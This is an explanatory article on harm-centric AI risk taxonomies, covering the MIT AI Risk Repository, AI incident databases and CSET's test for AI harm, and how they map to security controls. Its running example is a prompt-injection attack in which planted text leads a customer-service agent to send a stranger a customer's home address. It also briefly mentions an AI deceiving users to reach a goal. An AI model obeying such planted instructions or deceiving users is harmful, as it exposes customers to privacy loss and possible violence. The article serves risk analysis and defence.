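# AI risk taxonomies organised by harm, and how they connect to security controls

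## Harm, hazard, vulnerability and control, and four ways to sort a list of threats

An AI risk taxonomy is a list of the ways AI can go wrong, grouped under headings. Companies use these lists to check products before release, regulators use them to decide what to ask about, and researchers use them to count and compare failures. Some taxonomies group risks by type of attacker, some by technical weakness, and some by the harm people suffer, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury. Taxonomies of the last kind are called harm-centric. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public collection of AI risks, includes a largely harm-centric classification, as do several databases of AI incidents, which are events where an AI system contributed to harm.

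Security teams have to choose safeguards for the same systems, and each safeguard acts on something specific, such as a login, a permission or a network connection. How much a list of harms can help them choose depends first on the meanings of a few terms, which safety engineers, security engineers and lawyers use differently.

### One leak, step by step

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle its customer-service inbox. The agent is a language model that can read order records and send email. Someone trying to find a former partner sends a message that looks like a question about a late parcel, but one line tells the agent to find the latest order under the former partner's name and reply with the whole record. The agent complies, and the sender learns the former partner's home address.

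Harm is damage or loss to a person, a group, an organisation, property or the environment. Here it includes the customer's lost privacy, the cost of moving house, any violence that follows, and the retailer's fine.

A hazard exists before any harm occurs. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft product standards, defines it as a "potential source of harm". A store of home addresses connected to software that answers strangers is a hazard from the day it is installed, even if nobody ever sends a message.

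A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and the retailer has at least two. The language model does not reliably separate text it should read from instructions it should follow, and the lookup tool returns any customer's record to anyone who asks. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes vulnerabilities in procedures, supply chains and the way an organisation runs itself. Some AI lists use the word even more broadly. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a report from the AI Vulnerability Database about a model that rates the mood of a text. The model's ratings of a neutral sentence about where a film was shot showed a bias that depended on the country. This bias can occur without an attack, so it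 is a hazard rather than a vulnerability in the narrow sense.

The threat is the person, system or event that could cause the harm. NIST splits it into a threat source (here, the sender) and a threat event (sending the message). The mechanism is the specific attack, fault or use through which the harm occurs. In this example it is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read.

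A security control is a safeguard that prevents, detects or limits a breach or its effects. For example, the retailer could restrict the lookup tool to orders that belong to the sender's verified account, or hold back any outgoing email that contains a postal address. Mitigation is a broader term for any action that lowers the likelihood or impact of a risk. Tuning the agent so that it stops misquoting the refund policy is a mitigation but not a security control, because it doesn't guard against a breach.

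Put in order, the terms make a chain. NIST's version of it runs:

> threat source → threat event → vulnerability → adverse impact

A threat source initiates an event, the event exploits a vulnerability, and the result is an adverse impact, which is the harm. The mechanism is the sequence of steps between the source and the harm. The hazard is the standing situation that makes this sequence possible, and controls act on its steps. NIST adds predisposing conditions, which raise or lower the odds that an event does damage once it has begun. For example, a computer with no network connection is less exposed to network attacks, while an inbox that accepts email from anyone is more exposed to malicious messages. NIST also observes that most vulnerabilities in information systems trace back to controls that were not applied or were applied but still have some weakness, so a vulnerability and a missing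 or weak control are often the same thing.

*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) studies 35 incidents involving synthetic speech and calls such chains "pathways to harm", a term borrowed from environmental risk assessment. Its pathways include both the people responsible and the people affected, who are not always easy to tell apart. In a swatting attack, an anonymous caller uses a synthetic voice to send police to a school or a private home. The residents never interact with the speech generator, but the officers do. The caller has deceived the officers, yet they are also the ones who break down the door. The retailer's customer is in much the same position as the residents, and may never have exchanged a word with the agent.

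Real chains also branch. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. The leak could also happen by accident, if two customers share a name and the agent attaches the wrong record to a reply. One event can exploit several vulnerabilities and do several kinds of damage, and many different events can exploit the same vulnerability.

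### What counts as risk, and for whom

NIST treats risk as a function of how bad the impact would be and how likely it is. To find the likelihood, assessors estimate how likely the event is to start and how likely it is to do damage once started, then combine the two. If, to use invented figures, one message in 10,000 carried a planted instruction and the agent obeyed one in 20 of those, a million messages would bring 100 attempts and five leaks. NIST prescribes no formula for combining the estimates and also accepts plain grades from "very low" to "very high". ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm differently, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Under that scheme, the probability would also depend on whether the retailer notices the leak and warns the customer within the hour.

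The standards differ on whose loss they measure. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline for organisations of any kind, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC's product-safety guide considers only harm, and defines risk as the combination of its probability and severity. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same wording as the safety guide in its list of definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

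Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, labels the two approaches "organisational" and "product safety", and argues that they can lead to different ways of managing risk, because making a product work as intended may take different methods from preventing it from hurting people. Under the organisational approach, the retailer measures the leak by the fine and the lost custom, and weighs these against the wages that the agent saves. The product safety approach counts the customer's injury in full, even if nobody sues.

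NIST's later work on AI is hard to place on either side. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of an AI risk framework that NIST is now revising, follows ISO in allowing consequences to be positive or negative, and Leone de Castris puts the framework in the organisational group. But the framework considers harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet, which goes well beyond one company's objectives.

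Even the definition of "harm" varies. ISO/IEC limit it to injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so a leaked address is arguably not a harm unless it leads to one of these. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk in terms of harm but does not define harm. It does define a "serious incident" by its results: a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. A leak could count under that last item. Hutiri and colleagues use a broader wording, in which harm entails loss of value or damage to people, and this covers the leak even if no injury follows.

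Sorting applications by purpose can miss the leak entirely. The *Risk levels* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, lists customer service chatbots, spam filters and computer games among AI applications that present no particular risks. That seems fair for a chatbot that only generates replies. Connecting it to the order database and a mail account changes the hazard greatly, but it is still a customer service application.

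### Safety and security

People usually distinguish safety, which deals with unintended failure, from security, which deals with an adversary. By that rule, the mixed-up namesakes are a safety problem and the planted instruction is a security problem, although the customer loses the same thing in both cases.

The distinction matters in practice because an adversary reacts. If the agent confuses namesakes once in 50,000 replies, it will probably keep doing so at about that rate, so past records are a decent guide. NIST accordingly has assessors estimate the likelihood of accidents from historical evidence and other data, and the likelihood of attacks from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. It also warns of "threat shifting", in which attackers respond to a safeguard by waiting, picking a weaker target, spending more or changing their method. The invented one-in-20 figure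 may not hold, because a sender who fails can reword the message and try again.

The formal definitions of security and safety overlap, though. On the security side, NIST sorts threat sources into four classes: adversarial, accidental (a user's or administrator's error), structural (equipment or software that fails) and environmental (a flood, a power cut). On the safety side, ISO/IEC require drafters of standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. The AI Act uses the same term and extends it to interaction with other AI systems. Trying to coax an address out of a help desk is predictable enough to count as this kind of misuse.

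What the two fields set out to protect separates them more firmly than who caused the trouble. Information security protects three properties of information and the systems that hold it:

- Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people with permission to see it.
- Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information, and that its origin can be verified.
- Availability means that people can get at the information, reliably and in time, when they need it.

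The leak is a loss of confidentiality. If the sender had made the agent redirect a parcel, that would have been a loss of integrity, and a flood of junk messages that stalled the inbox would have been a loss of availability. Most definitions of *security control* in NIST's online glossary refer to these three properties, and in NIST's 2012 guide the impact of an event is the harm that follows from losing one of them. An agent that offers smaller refunds to customers with foreign names can do harm without the loss of any of the three. The definitions don't settle whether a security team should own that problem.

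### The same leak on four lists

Anyone who catalogues such cases has to choose among four obvious places to put this one, each on a different list.

| Sorted by | Where the leak goes | Question the order answers | Who usually asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Individual outsider seeking one person's data | Who would do this, and how do they work? | Threat-intelligence analysts |
| Vulnerability | Lookup tool with no check on the requester; model that obeys incoming text | What needs fixing? | Developers and security testers |
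| Asset | Customer order records | What do we hold that needs protecting? | System owners and continuity planners |
| Harm | Loss of privacy, possibly physical injury | Who gets hurt, and how badly? | Regulators, safety staff, incident researchers |

Each way of sorting the list groups the leak with different threats. On the attacker list, it appears with other things a lone outsider might try, such as guessing passwords. The mix-up of namesakes is left off this list because nobody attacked. On the vulnerability list, the leak becomes two entries, which two different teams may have to fix. On the asset list, it appears next to the accidental deletion of the order database. On the harm list, it could appear next to a speaker that records private conversations and a model that reproduces personal details from its training data, though these systems share almost no components with the retailer's.

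Security practice has a precedent for these choices. NIST distinguishes three starting points for a risk assessment:

1. A threat-oriented analysis begins with threat sources and events and develops scenarios from them. Vulnerabilities come in as the scenarios need them, and where there is an adversary, the analyst infers the impact from what the adversary intends.
2. A vulnerability-oriented analysis begins with exploitable weaknesses or predisposing conditions, and asks which events could exercise them and with what consequences.
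3. An asset/impact-oriented analysis begins with "impacts or consequences of concern and critical assets", and works back to the events that could lead to them and the sources that could seek them.

NIST thus combines into one approach what the table separates into two rows. This causes few problems for a company guarding its own records, since the asset and the loss usually belong to the same owner. It fits the retailer less well, because the asset is the retailer's database but the worst of the harm falls on somebody else. Starting from harm is already familiar in security, however. NIST mentions that some existing classifications of threat sources are organised by type of adverse impact, and that people generally group risks by type of impact when communicating them.

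According to NIST, the starting point of an analysis can bias the result and leave some risks unidentified, even though all three analyses consider the same factors in a different order and should in principle find the same risks. NIST therefore proposes a second analysis from another starting point, for instance adding an asset/impact-oriented analysis to a threat-oriented one.

Krawczyk and colleagues, who reviewed public sources on AI security for use in threat intelligence, sort them along similar lines into three groups. The AI Vulnerability Database is vulnerability-oriented. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, is adversary-oriented. The AI Incident Database and its accompanying harm classification are incident-oriented, and record who was harmed and how. The researchers find ATLAS the easiest to feed directly into security operations,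 and value the harm classification for deciding which threats deserve attention first. Their review has no separate group for asset-oriented sources, perhaps because each organisation has to draw up its own inventory of assets.

This division of labour implies that sorting a list of threats by harm could give safety and security work a common language and also make technical countermeasures harder to pick.

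## The MIT AI Risk Repository's two classifications

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a good test of those two claims because its makers assembled it from other people's lists. It consists of a public database of risks and two classifications. The Causal Taxonomy sorts risks by how they come about, and the Domain Taxonomy sorts them by subject, such as privacy or misinformation. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues explain how they built the repository in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), a preprint they revised and enlarged in April 2025.

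### Collecting other people's lists

The team defined AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI, a definition it took from the Society for Risk Analysis. Unlike the ISO/IEC definition, this one includes neither probability nor severity.

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. They looked for work on AI that combined a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The searches and suggestions from experts yielded 17,288 articles. Two authors screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from each decision and moved the articles most likely to be relevant up the queue. They stopped when they had met a set of conditions, including finding 50 irrelevant articles in a row, and left the other 9,343 unscreened.

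This shortcut nearly failed. The team had picked four key papers in advance to test it, and the software placed one of them several thousand articles down the queue. They switched to a different model, which placed the paper within the first two records. They read 91 articles in full and kept 43 documents: 21 from the search, 13 from following citations in both directions, and 9 suggested by experts.

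The team wanted lists that cover many kinds of risk, so they left out documents about a single sector, country, tool or category of risk. A catalogue made up only of attacks on AI systems, such as MITRE ATLAS, would probably not qualify. Much of what the repository contains about attacks therefore comes from general lists. The team also left out documents that describe the consequences of AI without naming specific risks, so a pure list of harms might not qualify either.

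Five of the authors then copied the risks into a spreadsheet, with the name, description and page number of each. They kept the original wording to record what the literature contains rather than their own reading of it. A "risk" in the repository is therefore an entry in a source document, and the total includes entries that overlap. For example, "Privacy risks" and a narrower entry beneath it about leaking sensitive information count separately. Three of the documents, from successive years, are by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and some of the risks in them are nearly identical.

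That total has more than doubled since the first public version, in August 2024, which held 777 risks from 43 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists three later rounds, which added 13 documents in December 2024, 9 in April 2025 and 9 in December 2025. The April round brought the repository to 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The December 2025 round added two lists drawn from real incidents, one based on 499 failures of generative AI and the other on 135 cases involving chatbots. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the journal version published on 30 March, gives the total as 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

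The latest counts for the MIT AI Risk Repository seem to be 1,725 risks and 74 frameworks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) still cited these figures in October 2026.

### Why there are two classifications

To sort the entries, the team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis, which goes roughly like this:

1. Choose the published classification that best suits the purpose.
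2. Sort a sample of risks into it.
3. Look at the risks that don't fit, and add, rename or split headings to make room for them.
4. Repeat with more risks until the headings work for the whole collection.

Starting from an existing list is faster than inventing headings. The drawback, which the team acknowledges, is that the list influences how they interpret later risks, which have to fit a structure that someone else designed for another purpose.

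The MIT AI Risk Repository places each risk in two classifications, one by cause and one by hazard or harm. The team could not work from a single starting list because some of the documents describe how, when or why a risk arises, with headings such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others list specific hazards and harms without exploring their causes. A single hierarchy would also have to repeat every cause under every harm, or every harm under every cause. For example, a careless developer might produce a model that discriminates or one that leaks personal data, and a bigoted developer might also produce one that discriminates. With two classifications, a user can filter for, say, discrimination that nobody intended.

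### Entity, intent and timing

The repository's classification of causes started from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which defines eight pathways by when and how an AI system becomes dangerous. This happens either before or after deployment, and either on purpose, by mistake, because of the system's environment, or independently, for example when the system improves itself. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under "after deployment, on purpose".

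The grid needed three rounds of changes. Coders found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a cause, and replaced it with "actor". An expert reviewer then objected that some AI systems are tools rather than agents, and that nobody calls a gun an actor, so the term became "entity". The team also reduced each question to two main answers and an "other".

| Question | Main answers | "Other" |
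|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human; AI system | Some other reason, or ambiguous |
| Intent: did the outcome match expectations? | Intentional: an expected outcome of pursuing a goal; unintentional: an unexpected one | The source does not specify |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Pre-deployment: before the AI is deployed; post-deployment: after training and deployment | No clear time |

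Deployment begins when end users, not only developers, are using the product. "Other" also includes risks that fit both main answers, such as the energy a model uses during and after training.

A harm can be "intentional" without being malicious. If a company automates a call centre and expects to dismiss the staff, the job losses are intentional even if the company regrets them. An AI system can also have intent under this definition, for example if it deceives its users to achieve a goal.

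The retailer's leak could be coded in different ways, depending on which part of the chain of events the source describes. "Attackers send messages that trick the agent into revealing customer data" would be human, intentional and post-deployment. "Developers fail to restrict the lookup tool" would be human, unintentional and pre-deployment. "The agent discloses personal data to strangers" would probably be AI and post-deployment, with the intent unclear.

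### Seven domains

The team started its classification by subject from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues, which divides risks into six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

One author tried these headings on 100 risks. The risks that most often did not fit were failures and limitations of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and failures of competition or governance. The team added a seventh domain for system failures and new subdomains for the rest. The same author then coded another 100 risks, and then the remaining 577 of the original 777. After that last round, the team separated AI systems that pursue their own goals from those that only have dangerous capabilities. The team later added a subdomain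 for multi-agent risks, which brought the number of subdomains to 24.

The table gives the seven domains with some of their subdomains. The shares are from the 2025 preprint.

| Domain | Some of its subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination; 1.3 unequal performance across groups | 15% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 Compromise of privacy; 2.2 security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% | 68% |
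| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information; 3.2 loss of consensus reality | 4% | 46% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud and scams | 16% | 71% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Relying too heavily on AI; 5.2 people losing control over decisions | 7% | 49% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental | 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs; 6.5 governance failure; 6.6 environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
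| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.3 lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency | 26% | 75% |

When linking the taxonomy to another framework, it's safer to match subdomains by name, because the numbers 4.2 and 4.3 can mislead. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page for the current repository, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks as 4.3.

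Some boundaries between categories are not clear from their titles. Subdomain 1.1 covers unequal treatment, such as a lender's model that wrongly rejects applicants of one race. Subdomain 1.3 covers systems that work less well for some people, such as a language model with little training text in their language. False statements a system produces inadvertently belong in domain 3, while deliberate disinformation campaigns belong in domain 4. Under subdomain 2.1, a model that correctly infers someone's illness from their questions has compromised their privacy, even if no record has leaked.

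Domain 7 covers the widest range of risks. One of its subdomains, AI welfare and rights, concerns harm to AI systems that might be sentient. Another covers risks that arise only when several AI systems interact. In one study that the team cites, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although all shared the goal of clearing a path.

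### What the percentages count

Of the 1,612 risks in the 2025 preprint, Slattery and colleagues placed 1,390 in the Causal Taxonomy and 1,409 in the Domain Taxonomy. They discarded 87 that did not meet their definition of risk, and others were too vague to code.

The entity causing the risk was an AI system in 41% of the coded risks, a human in 39% and "other" in 20%. Intent split almost evenly, with 34% intentional, 35% unintentional and 31% other. For timing, 62% of risks arose after deployment and only 13% before it. The most common combination, at 18%, was a human acting intentionally after deployment, followed by an AI system causing an unintended outcome after deployment, at 15%.

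These figures measure how often risk lists describe a risk in a particular way, which depends on several things besides what happens in the world. They therefore don't show that AI systems cause about two fifths of AI's harms.

The coders classified each risk according to how its source worded it, so a risk that begins with "the model generates" counts as caused by AI. Slattery and colleagues warn that writers who use such wording often hold developers responsible for the bias they describe. They also point out that reducing a risk attributed to AI usually requires a person to act differently.

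A subject's share of the coded risks also depends on how finely the documents divide it. Multi-agent risks and lack of transparency each make up 3% of the coded risks, but a third of the documents mention lack of transparency and only 5% mention multi-agent risks. The shares are equal because a few documents divide multi-agent failure into many headings.

The shares also shift when the team adds documents. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that in 2024 the repository attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. By April 2025, eight months later, the gap had shrunk from 17 points to two. This more likely reflects different wording in the 22 new documents than a change in how much AI systems are to blame.

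The distribution of risks also depends on who is describing them. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. They extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk and compared them with the MIT repository and with real incidents. Developers concentrated on technical issues such as bias and safety, whereas the researchers whose work the repository draws on gave more weight to broader social issues.

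The figures are still useful for finding gaps in the literature. No document reviewed in the 2025 preprint covers all 24 subdomains, and the median document covers 8. A company that adopts a single published list will therefore probably miss most of the subdomains. The MIT group covers frequency and severity in separate projects, an incident tracker and an expert survey.

### Is the Domain Taxonomy a list of harms?

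In the preprint, Slattery and colleagues say that the domain taxonomy classifies "hazards and harms", but in the abstract of the 2026 article they say that it classifies risks "by their effects". Golpayegani and colleagues similarly read it as a taxonomy of consequences and impacts. If that reading is right, every subdomain should name some damage or loss. Four subdomains show how far this is true.

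Unfair discrimination (1.1) is a harm. Someone who loses a mortgage or a job offer because of their race is harmed regardless of the kind of model behind the decision.

Lack of transparency (7.4) is a condition that can lead to harm, which makes it a hazard in the terms used for the retailer's leak. A film recommender that nobody can explain may never hurt anyone, but an equally opaque system that recommends medical treatment could hurt people badly, because doctors may not notice its errors. The subdomain's definition reflects this by starting with the difficulty of understanding AI decisions and then listing what the difficulty "can lead to", including mistrust and errors that nobody corrects.

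Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2) names a mechanism, despite the word "harm" in its title. Its definition begins with "Using AI systems to" and describes what people do with them. It groups cheaper malware with chemical weapons. Both involve using AI as a means of attack, but the resulting harms, such as a company's locked files and a poisoned town, have very little in common.

Governance failure (6.5) covers regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. It is an earlier cause, since weak oversight can contribute to discrimination, leaks, fraud and almost anything else on the list. The timing data support this, because governance failure is the only one of the 24 subdomains that authors place more often before deployment than after it.

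Sorting all 24 by their definitions gives roughly the following split. The shares are sums of the rounded figures in the 2025 preprint, so they add up to slightly less than 100%.

| What the subdomain names | Subdomains | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| A harm | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.1, 3.2, 5.2, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3, 6.6, 7.5 | about 37% |
| A use or misuse of AI | 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 5.1 | about 20% |
| A weakness, capability or behaviour of AI systems | 2.2, 3.1, 7.1, 7.2, 7.3, 7.4, 7.6 | about 36% |
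| A cause in the wider world | 6.4, 6.5 | about 5% |

Some of these placements are debatable. Counting exposure to toxic content (1.2) and unequal performance (1.3) as system behaviours lowers the share for harms to about 28%. Counting fraud (4.3) and false information (3.1) as harms raises it to about 45%. In both cases, more than half of the risks are under headings that name something other than a harm.

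Most of this comes from how the team built the taxonomy. Three of the six areas in Weidinger and colleagues' list had "harms" in their titles, although "malicious uses" was already an exception. The MIT team added headings for risks that didn't fit that list, and these tended to be weaknesses and causes. They account for every non-harm heading in the table except the four kinds of use and the subdomain on false information. Risk lists often include an entry such as "lack of robustness" with no mention of who gets hurt. The MIT team had promised to keep to its sources' wording, so it could not add the missing harm.

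The mixture makes the repository harder to search, because one chain of events can pass through several subdomains. Suppose a model is good at finding software flaws, which is a dangerous capability (7.2). A criminal uses it to break into a hospital (4.2), and patients' records leak (2.1). The team accepts that its domains overlap, but it files each risk under the single most relevant subdomain. If a source describes the whole chain in one entry, the coder has to file it under one of the three, and it won't appear under the other two. Filtering for 2.1 therefore can't be relied on to find every risk that ends in a loss of privacy.

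"Hazards and harms" is therefore a more accurate description than "effects". The taxonomy works as an overview of people's worries about AI, but it is only partly successful as a harm-centric taxonomy. If it helps security teams choose safeguards, that may be partly because some of its headings are not harms.

### What the database leaves out

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. One person extracted each risk, and one other person coded it. Two of the authors compared their decisions on which articles to include and agreed on 21 out of 23, but the coding can't be checked this way because each risk had only one coder. Choosing the "most relevant subdomain" also leaves plenty of room for judgement. The sources have weaknesses too, as only eight of the 65 documents in the 2025 preprint define risk explicitly, and 25 don't describe their methods in any detail.

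The database doesn't estimate how likely or serious each risk is, so its entries are closer to possible problems than to assessed risks. During development, an expert suggested recording severity and probability because policymakers would want them, but the team left this for future work. The database also doesn't show how one risk leads to another.

The database also doesn't separate what the team calls instrumental risks, such as a poorly trained model, from terminal risks, in which AI causes harm. The team lists this as a limitation. The subdomains mix hazards and harms in the same way.

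Among the fields missing from the classifications, two matter especially here: the threat vector, which is the route by which a threat reaches its target, and the type of harm, such as death or financial loss. The retailer's security engineer could look up the compromise of privacy and find many descriptions of leaks, but couldn't filter for leaks that happen through email or end in violence. People treat the repository as a list of harms, but its domains are subjects of concern rather than kinds of damage, which helps explain why it has no field for type of harm.

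Someone could add these fields, since the database is free to copy and change, and the team expects users to adapt it for narrower purposes such as technical risk evaluation. But Golpayegani and colleagues note that the taxonomy comes as spreadsheets, not in a formal machine-readable format, so software can't easily link its entries to other vocabularies.

### Sorting laws and standards by risk

In the Domain Taxonomy's largest test so far, researchers from MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used it to work out which risks government documents such as AI laws and standards cover. The documents come from AGORA, CSET's collection of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts. In a pilot on more than 950 documents, they first compared five language models with six human reviewers on a set of six documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance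 Landscape* (2026) reports that the project had grown to over 1,000 documents by April 2026. The researchers sort them by risk, industry, the people and organisations involved, and stage of the AI life cycle.

The results so far fit the split between harms and other headings. On an earlier dashboard of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the five subdomains with the most documents were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, compromise of privacy and lack of transparency. Of these, only compromise of privacy is a harm. The least covered subdomains included AI welfare, the devaluation of human work and the concentration of power, all of which are harms. This is perhaps to be expected, since lawmakers can require a company to test its product for weaknesses or explain its decisions, but it is much harder to write a rule against the gradual devaluation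 of human work.

The ranking is only a rough guide. The documents are mostly in English and from the United States, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that the majority are federal-level. Many are proposals rather than laws in force. The current map uses a snapshot from 23 March 2026, and a systematic check of the language models' classifications is still under way. The researchers have found that the models tend to classify a document as covering a risk when it merely contains language about governance. Nearly every law or standard contains such language, so the high rank of governance failure may be mostly due to this bias.

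## How incident databases classify harm

Incident databases collect reports, mostly from the news, of things that have gone wrong with AI, whereas the MIT AI Risk Repository collects descriptions of what could go wrong. The 2026 version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, gives counts from July of that year: over 16,600 entries in the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and over 1,500 in the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit maintains.

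Part of this gap comes from how the two databases find their cases. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. The AI Incident Database depends on people who submit reports and editors who look for more.

The databases also define an incident differently, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, show by comparing the wordings. For the AI Incident Database it is an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD requires actual harm, which the development, use or malfunction of AI may cause directly or indirectly, and lists four kinds:

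- injury or harm to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and includes events that only potentially caused harm. A self-driving car that runs a red light and just misses a pedestrian would therefore count as an incident in two of the three collections, but as a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

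### CSET's test for an AI harm

Georgetown's CSET worked out the most detailed test of whether a case counts. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, built it from about a year of labelling cases in the AI Incident Database. An AI harm needs four elements:

1. an entity, such as a person, a company, a place or the natural environment, that experienced
2. a harm event or harm issue (harm that happened, or harm that reasonably could have)
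3. with a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The third element works like the "but for" test in law. It requires that the harm would not have occurred if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently, but the AI need not be the only cause. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase don't count this as an AI harm, although the train ran on AI. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model was bad at recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians. Harm also counts when the AI works as its user intends, as with deepfake pornography.

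The framework lets its users define AI. For its own work on the AI Incident Database, CSET included machine learning and other contemporary techniques and excluded statistical and rule-based software. One odd result is that the harm from a kidney function equation used in American hospitals for decades counts as a harm but not as an AI harm, because it came from a formula. The equation contained a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients, and it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people.

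Many cases in the AI Incident Database do not meet CSET's definition. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show that 59 of the 82 cases CSET labelled in information and communication met it, but only 6 of the 15 in education did.

CSET then divides harms into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can verify it: injury, financial loss, or damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm includes biased treatment, hateful or false content, loss of privacy and violations of rights. One incident can involve both. The Dutch tax authority's system for detecting benefit fraud caused tangible harm by wrongly accusing thousands of families and pushing many into debt. It also caused intangible harm by treating a second nationality as a sign of risk.

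The last distinction is between harm that occurred and harm that may yet occur. Hoffmann and Frase imagine a car whose AI misses a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, running the light is a harm issue, because the same flaw could injure someone another day. Recording harm issues helps developers fix a weakness early, while recording harm events also shows whether existing mitigations work.

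CSET simplified some of this for the AI Incident Database. Its annotators separate events from issues only for tangible harm, because with intangible harm the two are too hard to tell apart and press reports give too little detail. They label only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment of a protected group, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Privacy has no category of its own, so in the case of the retailer whose agent gave away a customer's address, an annotator would have to record the loss of privacy as a violation of rights or leave it out. The cost of moving house would be a tangible harm.

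### Lists for the public and for governments

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) present the AIAAIC's classification in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They argue that existing taxonomies mostly serve practitioners and governments and overlook the wider public. More than 25 volunteers drafted the new taxonomy from earlier taxonomies, several human rights charters, and over 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC repository. They then labelled real cases, compared their answers, and rewrote definitions where they disagreed. The final taxonomy has nine top-level categories and 69 subcategories.

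AIAAIC's taxonomy divides harm much more finely than the OECD's four kinds, and because it covers algorithms in general, the kidney equation would fit. The OECD's list is worded more like a statute, with terms such as "critical infrastructure" and "applicable law", which probably makes it easier for regulators to adopt. Neither records how the system failed. *When AI Fails, What Works* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) criticises both for this, saying that AIAAIC's taxonomy lacks the technical depth engineers need and that the OECD's framework doesn't connect particular failures to particular remedies.

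### Recording causes and attacks

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) fills in the technical side. It has three linked lists: what the system was for, how its makers built it, and what technical fault led to the harm. News reports usually reveal the first and rarely the third, so Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, devised a procedure for making educated guesses:

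1. Label the system's goal from the report.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and see which methods those systems used.
3. Infer the likely method from these and from expert knowledge.
4. Infer the likely failure in the same way, now using both the goal and the method.

In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal was translation. Press coverage mentioned neural networks, and other translation incidents suggested that skewed and limited training data were the likely failures.

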